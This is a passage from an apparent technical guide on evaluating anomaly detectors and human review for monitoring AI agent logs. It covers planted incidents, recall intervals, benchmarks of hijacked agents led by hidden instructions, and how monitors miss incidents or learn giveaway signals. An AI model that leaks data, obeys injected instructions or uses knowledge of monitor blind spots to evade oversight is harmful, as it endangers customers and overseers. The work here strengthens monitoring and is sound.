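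Choosing a checkpoint using held-out normal graphs achieved little of this gain. Compared with using the last checkpoint, it raised AUROC by about 0.010 for the benchmark's 12 detectors and lowered it by about 0.008 for eight newer ones. A firm would therefore have done about as well by finishing the training and using the last checkpoint.

Part of the gain from choosing a checkpoint with test labels comes from noise. When Lu and Yan chose a checkpoint on one half of the test graphs and measured it on the other half, it beat the last checkpoint by 0.029. Choosing and measuring on the same half added another 0.036, because the highest of many noisy results will be high even if the checkpoints are equally good. When they shuffled the labels to remove any link to the graphs, the best checkpoint still appeared to gain 0.038.

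Eight of the 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan examined used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings. When test labels were not used this way, the AUROC of one detector, OCGTL, fell from 0.721 to 0.601, below the 0.621 of a simple method that combines graph sizes and other counts. But the benchmark's two leading detectors kept their places under all three checkpoint rules, so rankings may be more reliable than published scores.

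*Towards Truly Unsupervised Evaluation of Feature Selection* (Arshad, Rajabinasab and Zimek, 2026) criticises a similar practice in feature selection, where most of the common evaluations that researchers call unsupervised rely on labels. An evaluator who reads that a detector is "unsupervised" should ask whether only its training was done without labels, or also the choice of its settings, checkpoint and threshold.

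### Incidents that look ordinary

There is no direct way to tell which of the two worlds is closer to real agent logs, because nobody has a representative set of labelled incidents. However, several studies show how detectors fail when anomalies look ordinary on the features the detector uses.

Lu and Yan altered the structure of graphs while keeping their size the same. They tested eight detectors on each of six kinds of alteration. AUROC was 0.60 or less in 81% of the 48 combinations, although simply counting small substructures gave between 0.864 and 1.000. For the three kinds that involved molecules, 75% of combinations were at or below 0.60, but only 12.5% were when the alterations also made the molecules larger. Most of the detectors were therefore far more sensitive to size than to structure.

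The equivalent in an agent log is session length. A detector can get a high AUROC on a labelled data set because the incidents there are long, and then miss an incident of ordinary length. To check for this, an evaluator with a labelled data set can match each incident with harmless sessions of similar length and recalculate AUROC. Lu and Yan did this with graph size on six data sets, and the average AUROC of the eight detectors fell from 0.611 to 0.538.

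Reconstruction-based detectors, which score a record by how badly they restore it after compression, have a different weakness. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the common practice of choosing the detector that restores normal data most accurately, on the assumption that it will also be good at finding anomalies. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) explain why this assumption can fail in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*

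Selecting detectors by how accurately they reconstruct ordinary sessions can favour one that misses a leak. Suppose a firm has two kinds of ordinary session. In one the agent reads files and sends no email, and in the other it sends emails and reads no files. A detector that compresses each session to two numbers, files read and emails sent, reconstructs both kinds perfectly. It also perfectly reconstructs a session in which an agent reads 40 customer files and sends 40 emails with their contents, so the leak gets an anomaly score of 0. A detector that keeps only the number of files reconstructs the leak as 40 files and no emails, with a squared error of 40² = 1,600. But it gives an ordinary session with 40 emails the same error, so selecting by accuracy on ordinary sessions would favour the two-number detector.

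Yamaç and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the best detector can restore each ordinary kind of record but not mixtures of them. They show that a linear detector generally can't do this, and that training a nonlinear one only to restore normal data doesn't ensure it. They propose also training the detector on normal records that have been disturbed, so that it learns not to reproduce the disturbance. The guarantee covers only disturbances like those in training, so the method again relies on an assumption about what anomalies look like.

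They illustrate the problem with images of handwritten digits, following an earlier experiment by Bouman and Heskes. The detector trains on the digits 4, 5 and 7, and all other digits count as anomalies. An 8 gets a high score because it is hard for the detector to restore. But a 1 can be close to the shapes the detector has learned to restore, so it can get a low score even though the detector did not train on any 1s.

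Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, study an even harder case, in which a system starts to behave according to different rules while its measurements keep the same distribution as normal data. They call these events unknown unknowns and argue that most anomaly data sets don't represent them, because the anomalies in those data sets do differ in distribution from the normal data. They built eight benchmarks with conventional anomalies in both the training and test data, and unknown unknowns only in the test data. Existing time-series detectors did much worse on these benchmarks once Banerjee and Gupta removed two practices that inflate results.

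One of these practices is choosing the threshold using the test data and its labels. The other is point adjustment, which uses the true labels to turn missed points into hits. In its usual form, if a detector flags any point in an anomaly, the whole anomaly counts as detected. If an anomaly lasts 100 steps and a detector flags 1% of steps at random, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of them, so on average 63% of the anomaly counts as detected instead of 1%. Banerjee and Gupta found that with both practices in place, even untrained methods could match or beat the trained detectors.

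Their method did better on all eight benchmarks by estimating the rules that govern the system and checking whether new data follows them. The data therefore contained evidence of the events, but detectors that look for a shift in distribution missed it. A firm can sometimes check its agents' logs against rules too, for example that an identity check comes before every account change. But if the log doesn't contain the fact that makes a session an incident, as in the routine-incident world, no method or choice of features will reveal the incident.

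### What the measures are still useful for

Internal measures can support conclusions that don't depend on which logged events are incidents, such as whether the detector works as designed or whether the log has changed.

Label-free measures can reject broken or unstable detectors. A detector that gives nearly every session the same score, or scores sessions highly only because a field is missing, is broken whichever sessions contain incidents. A detector whose flags depend only on its random seed is also useless regardless of where the incidents are. The evaluator can identify one by refitting it with a different seed, because the two runs will share no more flags than two random lists would.

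A partly random detector can find every incident and still look unstable. If it flagged all 20 incidents in every run and filled the rest of its list at random, two runs would share only about 24 of their 2,000 flags. The firm should therefore average the ranks over many runs before rejecting an unstable detector. It also shouldn't reject a stable detector just because its IREOS or centrality score is low.

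To spot changes after an update, the firm has to keep the detector and its threshold fixed. If it refits the detector every month and flags the top 2,000 sessions, the number of flags will never change. With a fixed threshold, a rise from about 2,000 flags a month to 6,000 after an update shows that something has changed. The cause could be a new tool, a different log format or misbehaviour, and reviewers can read some of the additional flagged sessions to find out.

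The firm can also calculate the chance that a random session from this month scores higher than a random one from last month. This is the pseudo-AUROC with last month's sessions in place of the known normal ones. A value of 0.5 means no general shift in scores. Suppose an update makes agents skip identity checks in 50,000 of the million sessions, and the old detector scores all of these above every session from last month. The value rises by 0.025, to 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, while chance variation is only about 0.0004. A detector refitted to the new month could treat the same sessions as normal. But 20 new incidents would change the value by at most 0.00001, so a steady value is not evidence that there were no rare incidents.

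**Breaking ties.** If two detectors look equally good on all the firm's stronger evidence and reviewers don't have time to read both lists, the firm can choose the one with the higher centrality, because consensus measures beat a random pick in the comparison by Ma and colleagues. The firm should use a measure that takes little compute, and it shouldn't train a large pool of detectors just to break a tie. If the detectors use different features, splitting the review time between their lists is safer than choosing one.

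**Label-free measures are not a valid way to estimate recall.** An IREOS of 0.8 doesn't mean that the detector catches 80% of incidents, and raising it to 0.9 doesn't mean that the detector catches more. Ma and colleagues describe a way to link such measures to accuracy, called meta-learning. Researchers compute the measures on many past data sets that have labels, record how accurate each detector was, and train a model to predict accuracy from the measures. The less the past data sets resemble the new log, the less reliable the prediction is. A firm that has never labelled an incident would have to rely on data sets on subjects such as thyroid tests and handwritten digits, which give it little reason to trust a predicted recall for its agents.

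## Testing the detector with planted incidents

An evaluator who has no labelled incidents can estimate recall by planting some. A planted incident is a test session, built or altered to contain a known incident, that the evaluator puts through the monitoring. The share that the monitoring catches is an estimate of recall, but only for incidents that resemble the planted ones.

### Setting up the test

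The evaluator first lists the kinds of incident the firm wants to stop. The list should come from the harm an agent could do with its tools and from past incidents at this firm and others, not from what the detector measures. Suppose the firm chooses bulk exports of customer records, deletions of folders before they are backed up, and emails that send one customer's details to an outside address. It prepares 20 sessions of each kind.

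The evaluator can have an agent carry out the harmful task in a sealed copy of the firm's systems, with invented customers. This also tests the logging, because the detector can't score an action that the log didn't record. Alternatively, the evaluator can copy a harmless session from the log and alter it. This takes less work and keeps the irrelevant activity found in real work, but every later step has to fit the change. For example, if the altered session shows the agent deleting a folder, it can't show the agent opening a file in that folder two steps later.

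The evaluator then adds the planted sessions to the ordinary log, but should fit the detector first, because 20 similar exports could make one another look normal. The score threshold should also stay fixed, because if the firm always flagged the top 2,000 sessions, each planted session on the list would push a real one off it.

Planting all 60 sessions in one month could also make the reviewers more alert than usual. If the detector flagged 54 of them, reviewers would have 70 incidents among 2,054 flags, or one in 29, instead of the usual one in 125. Planting ten a month for six months would make the rate about one in 80.

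The reviewers shouldn't know which sessions are planted, but one or two people outside the team should keep a list of them. If a reviewer escalates a planted session, they can step in before anyone contacts customers about an invented leak. After the test, the firm should remove the planted sessions from its incident counts and from any data it uses to refit the detector.

### Recall by kind

Suppose the detector flags 54 of the 60 planted sessions.

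| Kind of incident | Planted | Flagged | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk export | 20 | 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| Deletion before backup | 20 | 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| Email to an outside address | 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| All | 60 | 54 | 90% | 80% to 95% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula. With p for the share flagged, n for the number planted and z = 1.96,

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

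If the detector flags every planted session, the lower limit is n / (n + 3.84). For 20 sessions this is 84%, so a detector that flags all 20 could still miss about one incident in six. The firm would need 73 planted exports, all flagged, to raise the lower limit to 95%.

The overall figure of 90% depends on the firm's choice to plant the same number of each kind. For real incidents,

expected recall = sum over kinds of (share of real incidents of that kind × recall for that kind)

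If every real incident is an outside email, expected recall is 70%, with an interval of about 48% to 85%. If emails make up 80% of real incidents and the other two kinds 10% each, expected recall is 76%. The test doesn't show which mix is right. It also doesn't measure recall for a kind of incident that nobody planted, such as opening a customer's file without permission, and the 90% can't be used as an estimate for that kind.

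The intervals assume that the planted sessions are independent tests. If the 20 exports were five near-copies of each of four scripts, the detector would have faced only about four independent tests, and the lower limit would fall to 51%. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, account for this in the intervals for one of their benchmarks by resampling whole groups of runs that share a task.

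A detector's recall can differ greatly between types of incident, so an overall figure can mislead. For the *AgentDrift* benchmark, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 12,536 artificial agent sessions. In some of them, the agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in content it reads, such as an email or a web page. A simple classifier trained on surface features caught 55.4% of these hijacked sessions. It caught 88.0% of those in which every later step served the attacker, 23.1% of those with a single delayed harmful step, and only 8.2% of those in which the agent recovered after one or two harmful steps. A firm that faced only this last type would therefore catch about one in 12 hijacks with this classifier.

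### How researchers make test anomalies

*TrajAD* starts from correct agent runs on tasks such as coding, mathematics and web browsing. It changes one step, usually in the middle of the run, and a language model then writes the remaining steps so that they follow from the error. The faults are of three kinds: the agent fails its task through bad reasoning or a wrong action, finishes but wastes steps, or carries on when the task is impossible or already done. Each altered run is paired with its original, which gives 63,484 runs in total.

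Human reviewers checked 500 of the runs and agreed with the automatic labels on the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and on its location in 94.5%. The paper's detector, a small language model trained on these faults, had a recall of 82.5% on runs held out from training, compared with 69.0% for the same model without that training. Many of these faults, such as a needless detour, would not count as incidents, but a firm could use the same procedure with its own list of harms.

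*Trajectory Guard* uses GPT-5 to insert one, two or three wrong steps into a good run. Some inserted steps make sense alone but don't belong to the task, such as closing the music app while looking up song charts. Others are malformed or dangerous tool calls. The detector achieved F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on two sets of these runs. It also had a recall of 0.86 on 3,802 faulty runs from an outside security benchmark and 0.92 on 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems.

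The outside results are better evidence that the detector works on faults GPT-5 didn't write, and the paper acknowledges that relying on synthetic faults risks circularity. But the outside sets contained no normal runs, so the paper could report only recall, and a detector that flagged every run would have scored 1.00. The detector's F1 also fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, so a firm whose sessions average 30 actions should plant incidents in sessions of that length.

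Generated anomalies can also help an evaluator choose between detectors. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, did this for images in four steps:

1. Take a small set of normal images, as few as ten, and set some aside.
2. Turn the others into artificial anomalies, either by pasting a piece of an image onto another part of it or by blending two normal images with an image generator.
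3. Mix the anomalies with the normal images that were set aside.
4. Compute each candidate detector's AUROC on the mixture and choose the highest.

They tried this with ten candidates on 329 tasks, each with one bird species, flower species or industrial product as the normal class. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method chose the best candidate. Guessing would be right on about one task in ten.

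| Images (number of tasks) | Blended images | Cut and paste | Always the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200) | 109 | 62 | 32 |
| Flowers (102) | 62 | 37 | 49 |
| Industrial products, MVTec-AD (15) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Industrial products, VisA (12) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Blending worked well for birds and flowers, where the real anomalies were other species, but failed on the industrial products, where an anomaly might be one bent pin on a chip. Fung and colleagues found that real defects lay close to the normal images and resembled the cut-and-paste anomalies more than the blended ones, but the cut-and-paste anomalies were no better for finding the best candidate. They also looked for a mathematical guarantee that the ranking on artificial anomalies would carry over to real ones, but found no tight bound.

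Anomalies that are too easy to detect don't help much in comparing detectors. When Fung and colleagues used unrelated photographs as the anomalies, most AUROCs were close to 1.0, and the resulting ranking of the candidates had almost no correlation with the true ranking. The firm's exports and deletions have the same limitation. If two detectors both flag all 40 of these, the firm can use only the emails to choose between the detectors.

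### What counts as an anomaly

An evaluator who plants test cases also has to decide what the detector should catch, and this decision can change which detector looks best. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, showed this with a simulated robot arm that had learned by trial and error to pick up a box and move it. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 runs in the conditions it was trained for. They then changed the conditions in five ways, including making the box 20 times heavier and placing it near the edge of the table, and recorded 100 runs of each.

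The comparison covered three detectors. The first measures how far the current state is from states seen in training. The second predicts the next few states from the sequence so far, and the third predicts how each action will change the surroundings. The second and third score each moment by how wrong their prediction was.

Under the first definition, every moment of a run with changed conditions counts as an anomaly. Under the second, the detector has to raise an alarm early enough that stopping the arm can prevent a dangerous drop of the box. Haider and colleagues set the alarm threshold for this test using only undisturbed runs.

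| | Distance from known states | Sequence prediction | Action prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC, any changed condition | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Average recall, dangerous drops caught in time | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Recall with the heavy box | 10% | 13% | 43% |
| Recall with the box near the edge | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| Average false positive rate | 85% | 84% | 81% |

The detectors are practically tied on AUROC. Action prediction is the best on average at raising timely alarms, but the simple distance measure is better when the box starts in an unusual place, because a single state is enough to show the box's position. A heavy box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it. The rates for individual conditions are rough, since there were only 30 dangerous runs with the heavy box and 12 with the box near the edge.

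The definitions differ so much because changing the conditions usually did no harm. Of the 500 disturbed runs, 198 contained a dangerous drop, and stopping the arm earlier could have prevented 151 of those. Task success was also a poor guide to safety. The arm delivered the heavy box in 82 of 100 runs, but 30 of the 100 included a dangerous drop. The high false positive rates in the table show that the detectors mostly couldn't separate harmless changes from dangerous ones.

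A firm could make the same mistake by planting sessions that are merely strange, such as ones with an unfamiliar tool, and reporting the share it catches as recall. Planted incidents should contain the harm itself. The firm should also plant harmless sessions that resemble incidents. Pinjari and Saint-Germain included 1,500 of these, such as one in which a colleague asks for a document to be forwarded to the company's own audit address. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the look-alikes. With attacks making up 2% of sessions, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were look-alikes.

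A person should check the labels of such sessions, because the language model that Pinjari and Saint-Germain used to screen their data misclassified the look-alikes.

### Planted sessions that give themselves away

A detector can catch planted incidents by recognising how they were made. Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier that uses only which words occur in a session, and it had an AUROC of 0.999 on the AgentDrift data. They found that each category of session had its own stock phrasing. The word "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of several commercial models, the same classifier scored 0.520, about the same as guessing. All five detectors that they trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.473 and 0.520 there.

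AgentDojo's hijacked runs can also be identified by fixed wording. Five phrases occur in 99.6% of them and in none of the harmless runs, so a rule that searches for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. A released language-model monitor trained on neither benchmark reached 0.930 on AgentDojo, which suggests that hijacking is detectable there and that the trained detectors had learned the wrong signal.

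A detector can also find a planted fault from its position. In early tests for *TrajAD*, models located the faulty step correctly about 71.5% of the time but often failed to identify what was wrong with it, possibly because the planting procedure favours steps in the middle of a run. In *Trajectory Guard*, inserting steps makes the faulty version of a run longer than the original, so comparing the detector with a session-length baseline is especially important there.

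Evaluators can test whether a suspected giveaway affects a detector's results. Each AgentDrift session has an invented user with a name, employer and contacts. Because of a fault in the generation process, most of these users appeared in only one category of session in four of the five subject areas, so a detector could have memorised which names went with which category. But when Abbasi and colleagues split the data so that no user appeared in both training and test sessions, they found no clear drop in AUROC in any of 25 comparisons.

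The firm can check the test with harmless controls. For each planted email to an outside address, it makes another session in the same way, except that the email goes to an address the customer has approved. If the detector flags 14 of the 20 leaks and none of the controls, it is responding to something about the leaks. If it also flags 13 of the controls, it is mostly responding to how the sessions were made, and its recall for real leaks could be far below 70%. As another check, reviewers can guess after the test which of the sessions they read were planted.

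### Choosing the kinds and reusing the test

A test with planted incidents can overstate recall even if every session is realistic. The people who built the detector know what it measures, so they may think first of incidents it can detect. For example, a team whose detector counts tool calls will easily think of an agent that makes 500 of them. Someone who doesn't know the detector's features should therefore write at least some of the incidents.

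Reusing planted sessions causes a different problem. Suppose the firm studies the six emails that the detector missed, adds a feature for outside addresses, and reruns the test. If the detector now flags all 20, the firm has learned only that it fixed those six cases. To estimate recall for other leaks, it needs planted emails that it didn't use to make the change.

Chance adds to the overstatement. If the firm tried ten versions of the detector, each with a true recall of 70% on emails and with independent errors, the highest-scoring version would flag about 17 of the 20 on average. The firm would report a recall of 85% for a detector that is no better than the other nine. It should use one set of planted sessions to choose a version and a fresh set to measure it.

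Testing on new sessions of a familiar kind still doesn't show how the detector handles an unfamiliar kind. To test this, the firm can develop the detector using only the exports and deletions, then test it on the emails. This covers only kinds of incident that somebody thought of. *TrajAD* reports a partial version of this test, in which a detector was trained on four subject areas and tested on a fifth, where agents act in simulated physical surroundings. Its F1 score, averaged over normal and faulty runs, was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% it reached when training included that area. But all five areas had the same three kinds of fault, so the result is evidence about new tasks and not about new kinds of fault.

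Such checks are uncommon in published work. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of detectors for agent sessions, including those of *TrajAD* and *Trajectory Guard*. Six did not test the detector on data from a second source, and the other five did so only partially. In test sets that mixed faulty and normal sessions, between 16% and 86% of sessions were faulty, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

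Real past cases avoid some of these problems because nobody designed them with the detector in mind. Anthropic, for example, tested its new monitors on the Claude Mythos 5 incident. But real cases are scarce. A detector that caught all seven of the runs Anthropic disclosed would have a recall of 100%, but the lower confidence limit would be only 65%, and the incidents are closely related. *OpenClawBench* (2026) has more real agent runs, with 2,646 in its test set, and labels faults such as ignored errors and weak evidence. These are ordinary working faults, so they are better evidence of task quality than of serious harm.

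The firm also has to renew its planted sessions. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent logs and the anomalies in them go out of date as the underlying language models change. Researchers can regenerate the benchmark with new models, and the 25 detection methods tested on it were not robust across models. If the firm replaces the model behind its agent, last year's recall of 70% on emails was measured on sessions that the new agent may never produce.

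### Counting catches up to escalation

A flag protects the firm only if somebody acts on it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, makes this point about AI companies that monitor their own agents. These companies build artificial attack transcripts and check whether an AI monitor flags them, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the number of transcripts flagged at Anthropic at roughly 100,000 a week, of which people read about 50.

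GovAI recommends that companies report what share of agent output they monitor, what share of artificial attacks reach a human reviewer, and what share of those the reviewer escalates. For example, a firm might put an AI judge between its detector and its reviewers to discard flags that look harmless, then count its planted sessions at each stage.

| | Planted | Flagged | Sent to a reviewer | Escalated |
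|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk export | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Deletion before backup | 20 | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Email to an outside address | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| All | 60 | 54 | 48 | 40 |
| Share of planted sessions | 100% | 90% | 80% | 67% |

The detector flags 90% of the planted sessions, the judge forwards 89% of those to the reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 83% of what they receive. Each stage looks good on its own, but together they catch 67% of the planted sessions (interval 54% to 77%). The rate for emails is 40% (interval 22% to 61%), which the overall rate doesn't show.

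The counts also show which stages to improve. The monitoring failed to catch 12 of the 20 planted emails. The detector missed six, the judge discarded three, and the reviewers dismissed three, so a better detector would help most with emails. The detector missed none of the deletions, so for those the firm should look at the judge's instructions and at what the reviewers see when they open a session containing a deletion.

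Inserting sessions into the log doesn't test whether the log is complete. If only 90% of the firm's agent activity reached the detector, and incidents were equally common in the rest, the 67% detection rate would fall to 60%. The firm can check for such gaps by running some planted incidents on live systems that are safe to use, one for each route by which agents work, and looking for them in the log.

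GovAI also asks companies to report the time between an attack and its detection. For a planted session, the firm can record when the harmful step happened and when a reviewer escalated it. A monthly review might find that an agent emailed out a customer file three weeks earlier, which is soon enough to warn the customer but too late to stop the email. The firm should report the delay separately for each kind of incident, because some leave less time to respond. A deleted folder, for example, may be recoverable only until the next backup overwrites the last good copy.

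## Reviewing flagged and unflagged sessions

Planted sessions measure recall only for the kinds of incident that somebody thought to plant. To learn about the real incidents in its log, the firm needs people to read sessions and label them. Its reviewers can read 5,000 sessions a month, so what they learn depends on which sessions the firm gives them.

### Setting the threshold by review capacity

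Reading agent sessions is slow. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which examined agents in industrial workflows, reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each session. *Counsel* (2026) reports about 20 minutes for customer-service sessions and 30 for sessions that involve code. Reading 5,000 sessions takes 833 hours at 10 minutes each and 2,500 hours at 30 minutes each. If one person can read for 140 hours a month, the firm needs 6 to 18 reviewers to finish within a month.

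The threshold has to fit this capacity. The firm can sort one month's sessions by score and set the threshold at the score of the 2,000th, which leaves 3,000 reviews for unflagged sessions. It should then keep that threshold fixed. If a later month produces 6,000 flags, reviewers who mainly want to stop incidents can start with the highest scores, or avoid near-copies by using a reading order like that of Zhong and colleagues. If they also want to measure precision, they need to read a random sample of the flagged sessions, because the highest-scoring third may contain more incidents than the rest.

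Verdicts on the flags help the firm judge whether the threshold is sensible. Suppose it splits the 2,000 flags into four bands of 500 by score. If each band contains four incidents, there are probably more just below the threshold. If the bands contain 12, 3, 1 and 0, from highest to lowest, lowering the threshold would probably add little, although the detector may be scoring some other kind of incident as ordinary. If a review costs $10 and stopping an incident saves $5,000, reading a band is worth the cost when more than one session in 500 is an incident.

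If the reviewers read all 2,000 flags and confirm 16 incidents, precision for that month is 0.8%, with no sampling error. If they read a random 500 and confirm four, the estimate is also 0.8%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.0%, so the full set of flags could contain from 6 to 41 incidents.

### Reading a random sample of the rest

Verdicts on flagged sessions don't show how many incidents the detector missed. With 16 confirmed incidents among the flagged sessions, recall is 80% if the detector missed four others and 1.6% if it missed 984. *Evaluation Methodology for Network Anomaly Detection* (Anjum, 2026) notes that a missed event leaves no record until a user reports its effect, so the labels an operator collects from alarms are incomplete "on exactly the side that matters most".

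The firm's reviewers use their other 3,000 reviews on a random sample of the 998,000 unflagged sessions, and find no incident. If a share r of the unflagged sessions are incidents, the chance of finding none in n random reviews is

P(no incident) = (1 − r)ⁿ

The upper limit for r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

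r ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients. For the firm, the upper limit is 3/3,000 = 0.1%, so up to about 998 incidents could have been missed among 998,000 sessions. With the 16 confirmed incidents, recall could be anywhere from 1.6% to 100%.

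The 5% is a convention. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records match a description, uses 10%, so its limit is 2.303/n. That would lower the firm's upper limit from 998 missed incidents to 766. However, the service never reports an upper limit below 1%, which would be 9,980 missed incidents for the firm. *SignalCount* also notes that sampling without replacement, as the firm's reviewers do, makes an empty sample slightly less likely than the formula implies, so the limit is conservative.

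If the sample contains no incidents, the firm shouldn't report a recall of 100%. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that people who evaluate their own searches for legal documents have an incentive to read a small sample so that they find no misses. Suppose the detector missed four incidents and its true recall was 80%. A sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions would contain none of the four 98.8% of the time, and the estimated recall would be 100%. In most of the remaining cases, the sample would contain one, which would stand for 333 missed incidents and bring the estimate down to 4.6%.

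Webber recommends reporting an interval calculated by simulation. The evaluator uses the sample to work out how likely each possible number of incidents is, separately for the flagged and unflagged parts. The evaluator then draws one number for each part according to those probabilities, calculates recall, repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The firm would get an interval of about 2% to 100%. In Webber's simulated legal searches, the common method based on the normal distribution produced 95% intervals that contained the true recall only 86% of the time. The common method also gave one team in a real search competition an upper limit of 107%.

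Evaluators sometimes use a standard sample size without checking whether it suits their problem. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation" among legal reviewers on samples of 2,399 documents. A sample that size can estimate the share of relevant documents among the unread ones to within two percentage points. For the firm, two percentage points would be almost 20,000 sessions.

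The share of unflagged sessions that are harmless is also easy to mistake for recall. To collect examples of a type of software failure, *TensorBound* (2026) filtered a set of records and had people read 600 of the excluded ones. Four were real failures, so the filter was right about 99.33% of them, with a lower limit of 98.53%. The records it kept included 264 real failures. At that rate, if the filter had excluded 10,000 records, it would have missed about 67 failures and its recall would be 80%. If it had excluded 100,000, its recall would be 28%. In the firm's log, more than 99.99% of the unflagged sessions would be harmless even if the detector missed all 20 incidents.

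Reviewers need to read a very large random sample to find rare incidents. If the detector missed all 20 incidents, the chance that a random sample of n unflagged sessions contains none of them is about (1 − n/998,000)²⁰. This falls to 5% when n is about 139,000, which is nearly four years of work at 3,000 reviews a month. If the detector missed only four, reviewers would have to read about 526,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

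Measuring recall takes even more reading. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of random reviews needed is

reviews = recall × (1 − recall) / (standard error² × base rate)

At the firm's base rate, estimating a recall of 80% with a standard error of 10 percentage points would require reviewing 800,000 randomly sampled sessions, or roughly 440,000 after allowing for the log having only a million sessions.

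Webber also tested how to divide reviews between flagged and unflagged items. Assigning about 20% of reviews to flagged items and 80% to the rest gave close to the narrowest interval for recall in the cases he tried. With this split, the firm would read 1,000 flagged sessions and 4,000 others. The limit on missed incidents would fall from 998 to 749, but the reviewers would expect to find only eight of the 16 flagged incidents. Reading all 2,000 flagged sessions is a better use of the firm's time because it wants to stop incidents as well as count them.

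### Sampling more heavily at higher scores

If the detector works at all, missed incidents are more likely to lie just below the threshold than at the bottom of the ranking. The firm can therefore divide the unflagged sessions into bands by score and read a larger share of the sessions in the higher bands.

| Rank by score | Sessions | Read | Chance of being read | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 4 | 4 |
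| 10,001 to 100,000 | 90,000 | 500 | 1 in 180 | 180 |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 500 | 1 in 1,800 | 1,800 |

Each incident that the reviewers find then has to count for more than one:

estimated missed incidents = sum of 1 / (chance of being read) over the incidents found

An incident in the top band has a one in four chance of being read. It counts as 4 if a reviewer reads it and 0 otherwise, so it adds 1 to the estimate on average. This makes the estimate unbiased, although any single estimate can be far off. If the reviewers find three incidents, all in the top band, the weighted estimate is 12 missed incidents. Without weights, the estimate would be 3/3,000 × 998,000 = 998.

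If all four missed incidents are in the top band, the reviewers have a 68% chance of finding at least one, compared with 1.2% for a plain random sample. But if the four are at ranks 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000, the chance falls to 0.7%, and finding one of the lower three would give an estimate of 1,800 missed incidents. Concentrating on high scores is therefore worse than plain random sampling for finding incidents that the detector scores as ordinary, such as the files opened without permission.

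It also weakens what the firm can conclude from a sample with no incidents. All the missed incidents could be in the lowest band, where the reviewers read only 500 sessions, so the limit becomes 3/500 × 900,000 = 5,400 instead of 998. The firm shouldn't calculate a limit for each band and add them up, which would give 5,952. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5%.

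Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing some plain random sampling into the weighted sample as a compromise. If the firm chose 1,000 of the 3,000 sessions at random from all unflagged sessions and the other 2,000 from the top band, the limit after a sample with no incidents would be about 2,994. The chance of finding at least one of four incidents in the top band would still be about 68%. They prove that such estimates approach the true value as the sample grows, provided every session that could contain an incident has some chance of being read. If the firm skipped all sessions with fewer than three actions to save time, no weights could correct for incidents in those sessions.

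Marchant and Rubinstein tested a method that adjusts the sampling as labels come in. It was best or tied for best on six of seven data sets. On a set of product listings with one matching pair for every 1,075 non-matching pairs, plain random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of methods that favoured likely matches. The firm would probably gain less. The tests used scores from classifiers, most of which were good at their task, whereas an anomaly score may have little to do with harm. Even the rarest positives in the tests were also about 15 times as common as the firm's incidents.

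### Estimating misses from two detectors

Ecologists developed capture-recapture to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many animals in the next catch are marked. The firm can treat two detectors as the two catches. Suppose reviewers read all the flags from both and confirm 12 incidents from detector A and 10 from detector B, with six in common.

| | B flags | B misses |
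|---|---|---|
| A flags | 6 | 6 |
| A misses | 4 | ? |

B flagged six of A's 12 incidents, or half. If B also flags half of all incidents, its 10 incidents imply a total of 20:

total = A's incidents × B's incidents / incidents in common = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The reviewers have seen 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different incidents, so both detectors missed an estimated four others. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the detectors had only five incidents in common, the estimated total would be 24 instead of 20.

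The calculation assumes that the detectors' successes are independent and that each detector is as likely to catch one incident as any other. Suppose there were another 20 incidents in which an agent opened a file without permission, and neither detector could recognise them. The counts of 12, 10 and 6 and the estimate of 20 would stay the same, but the true total would be 40. As *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) explains, the cases that no source caught are unobservable by definition, so the firm can't directly check how many incidents both detectors missed.

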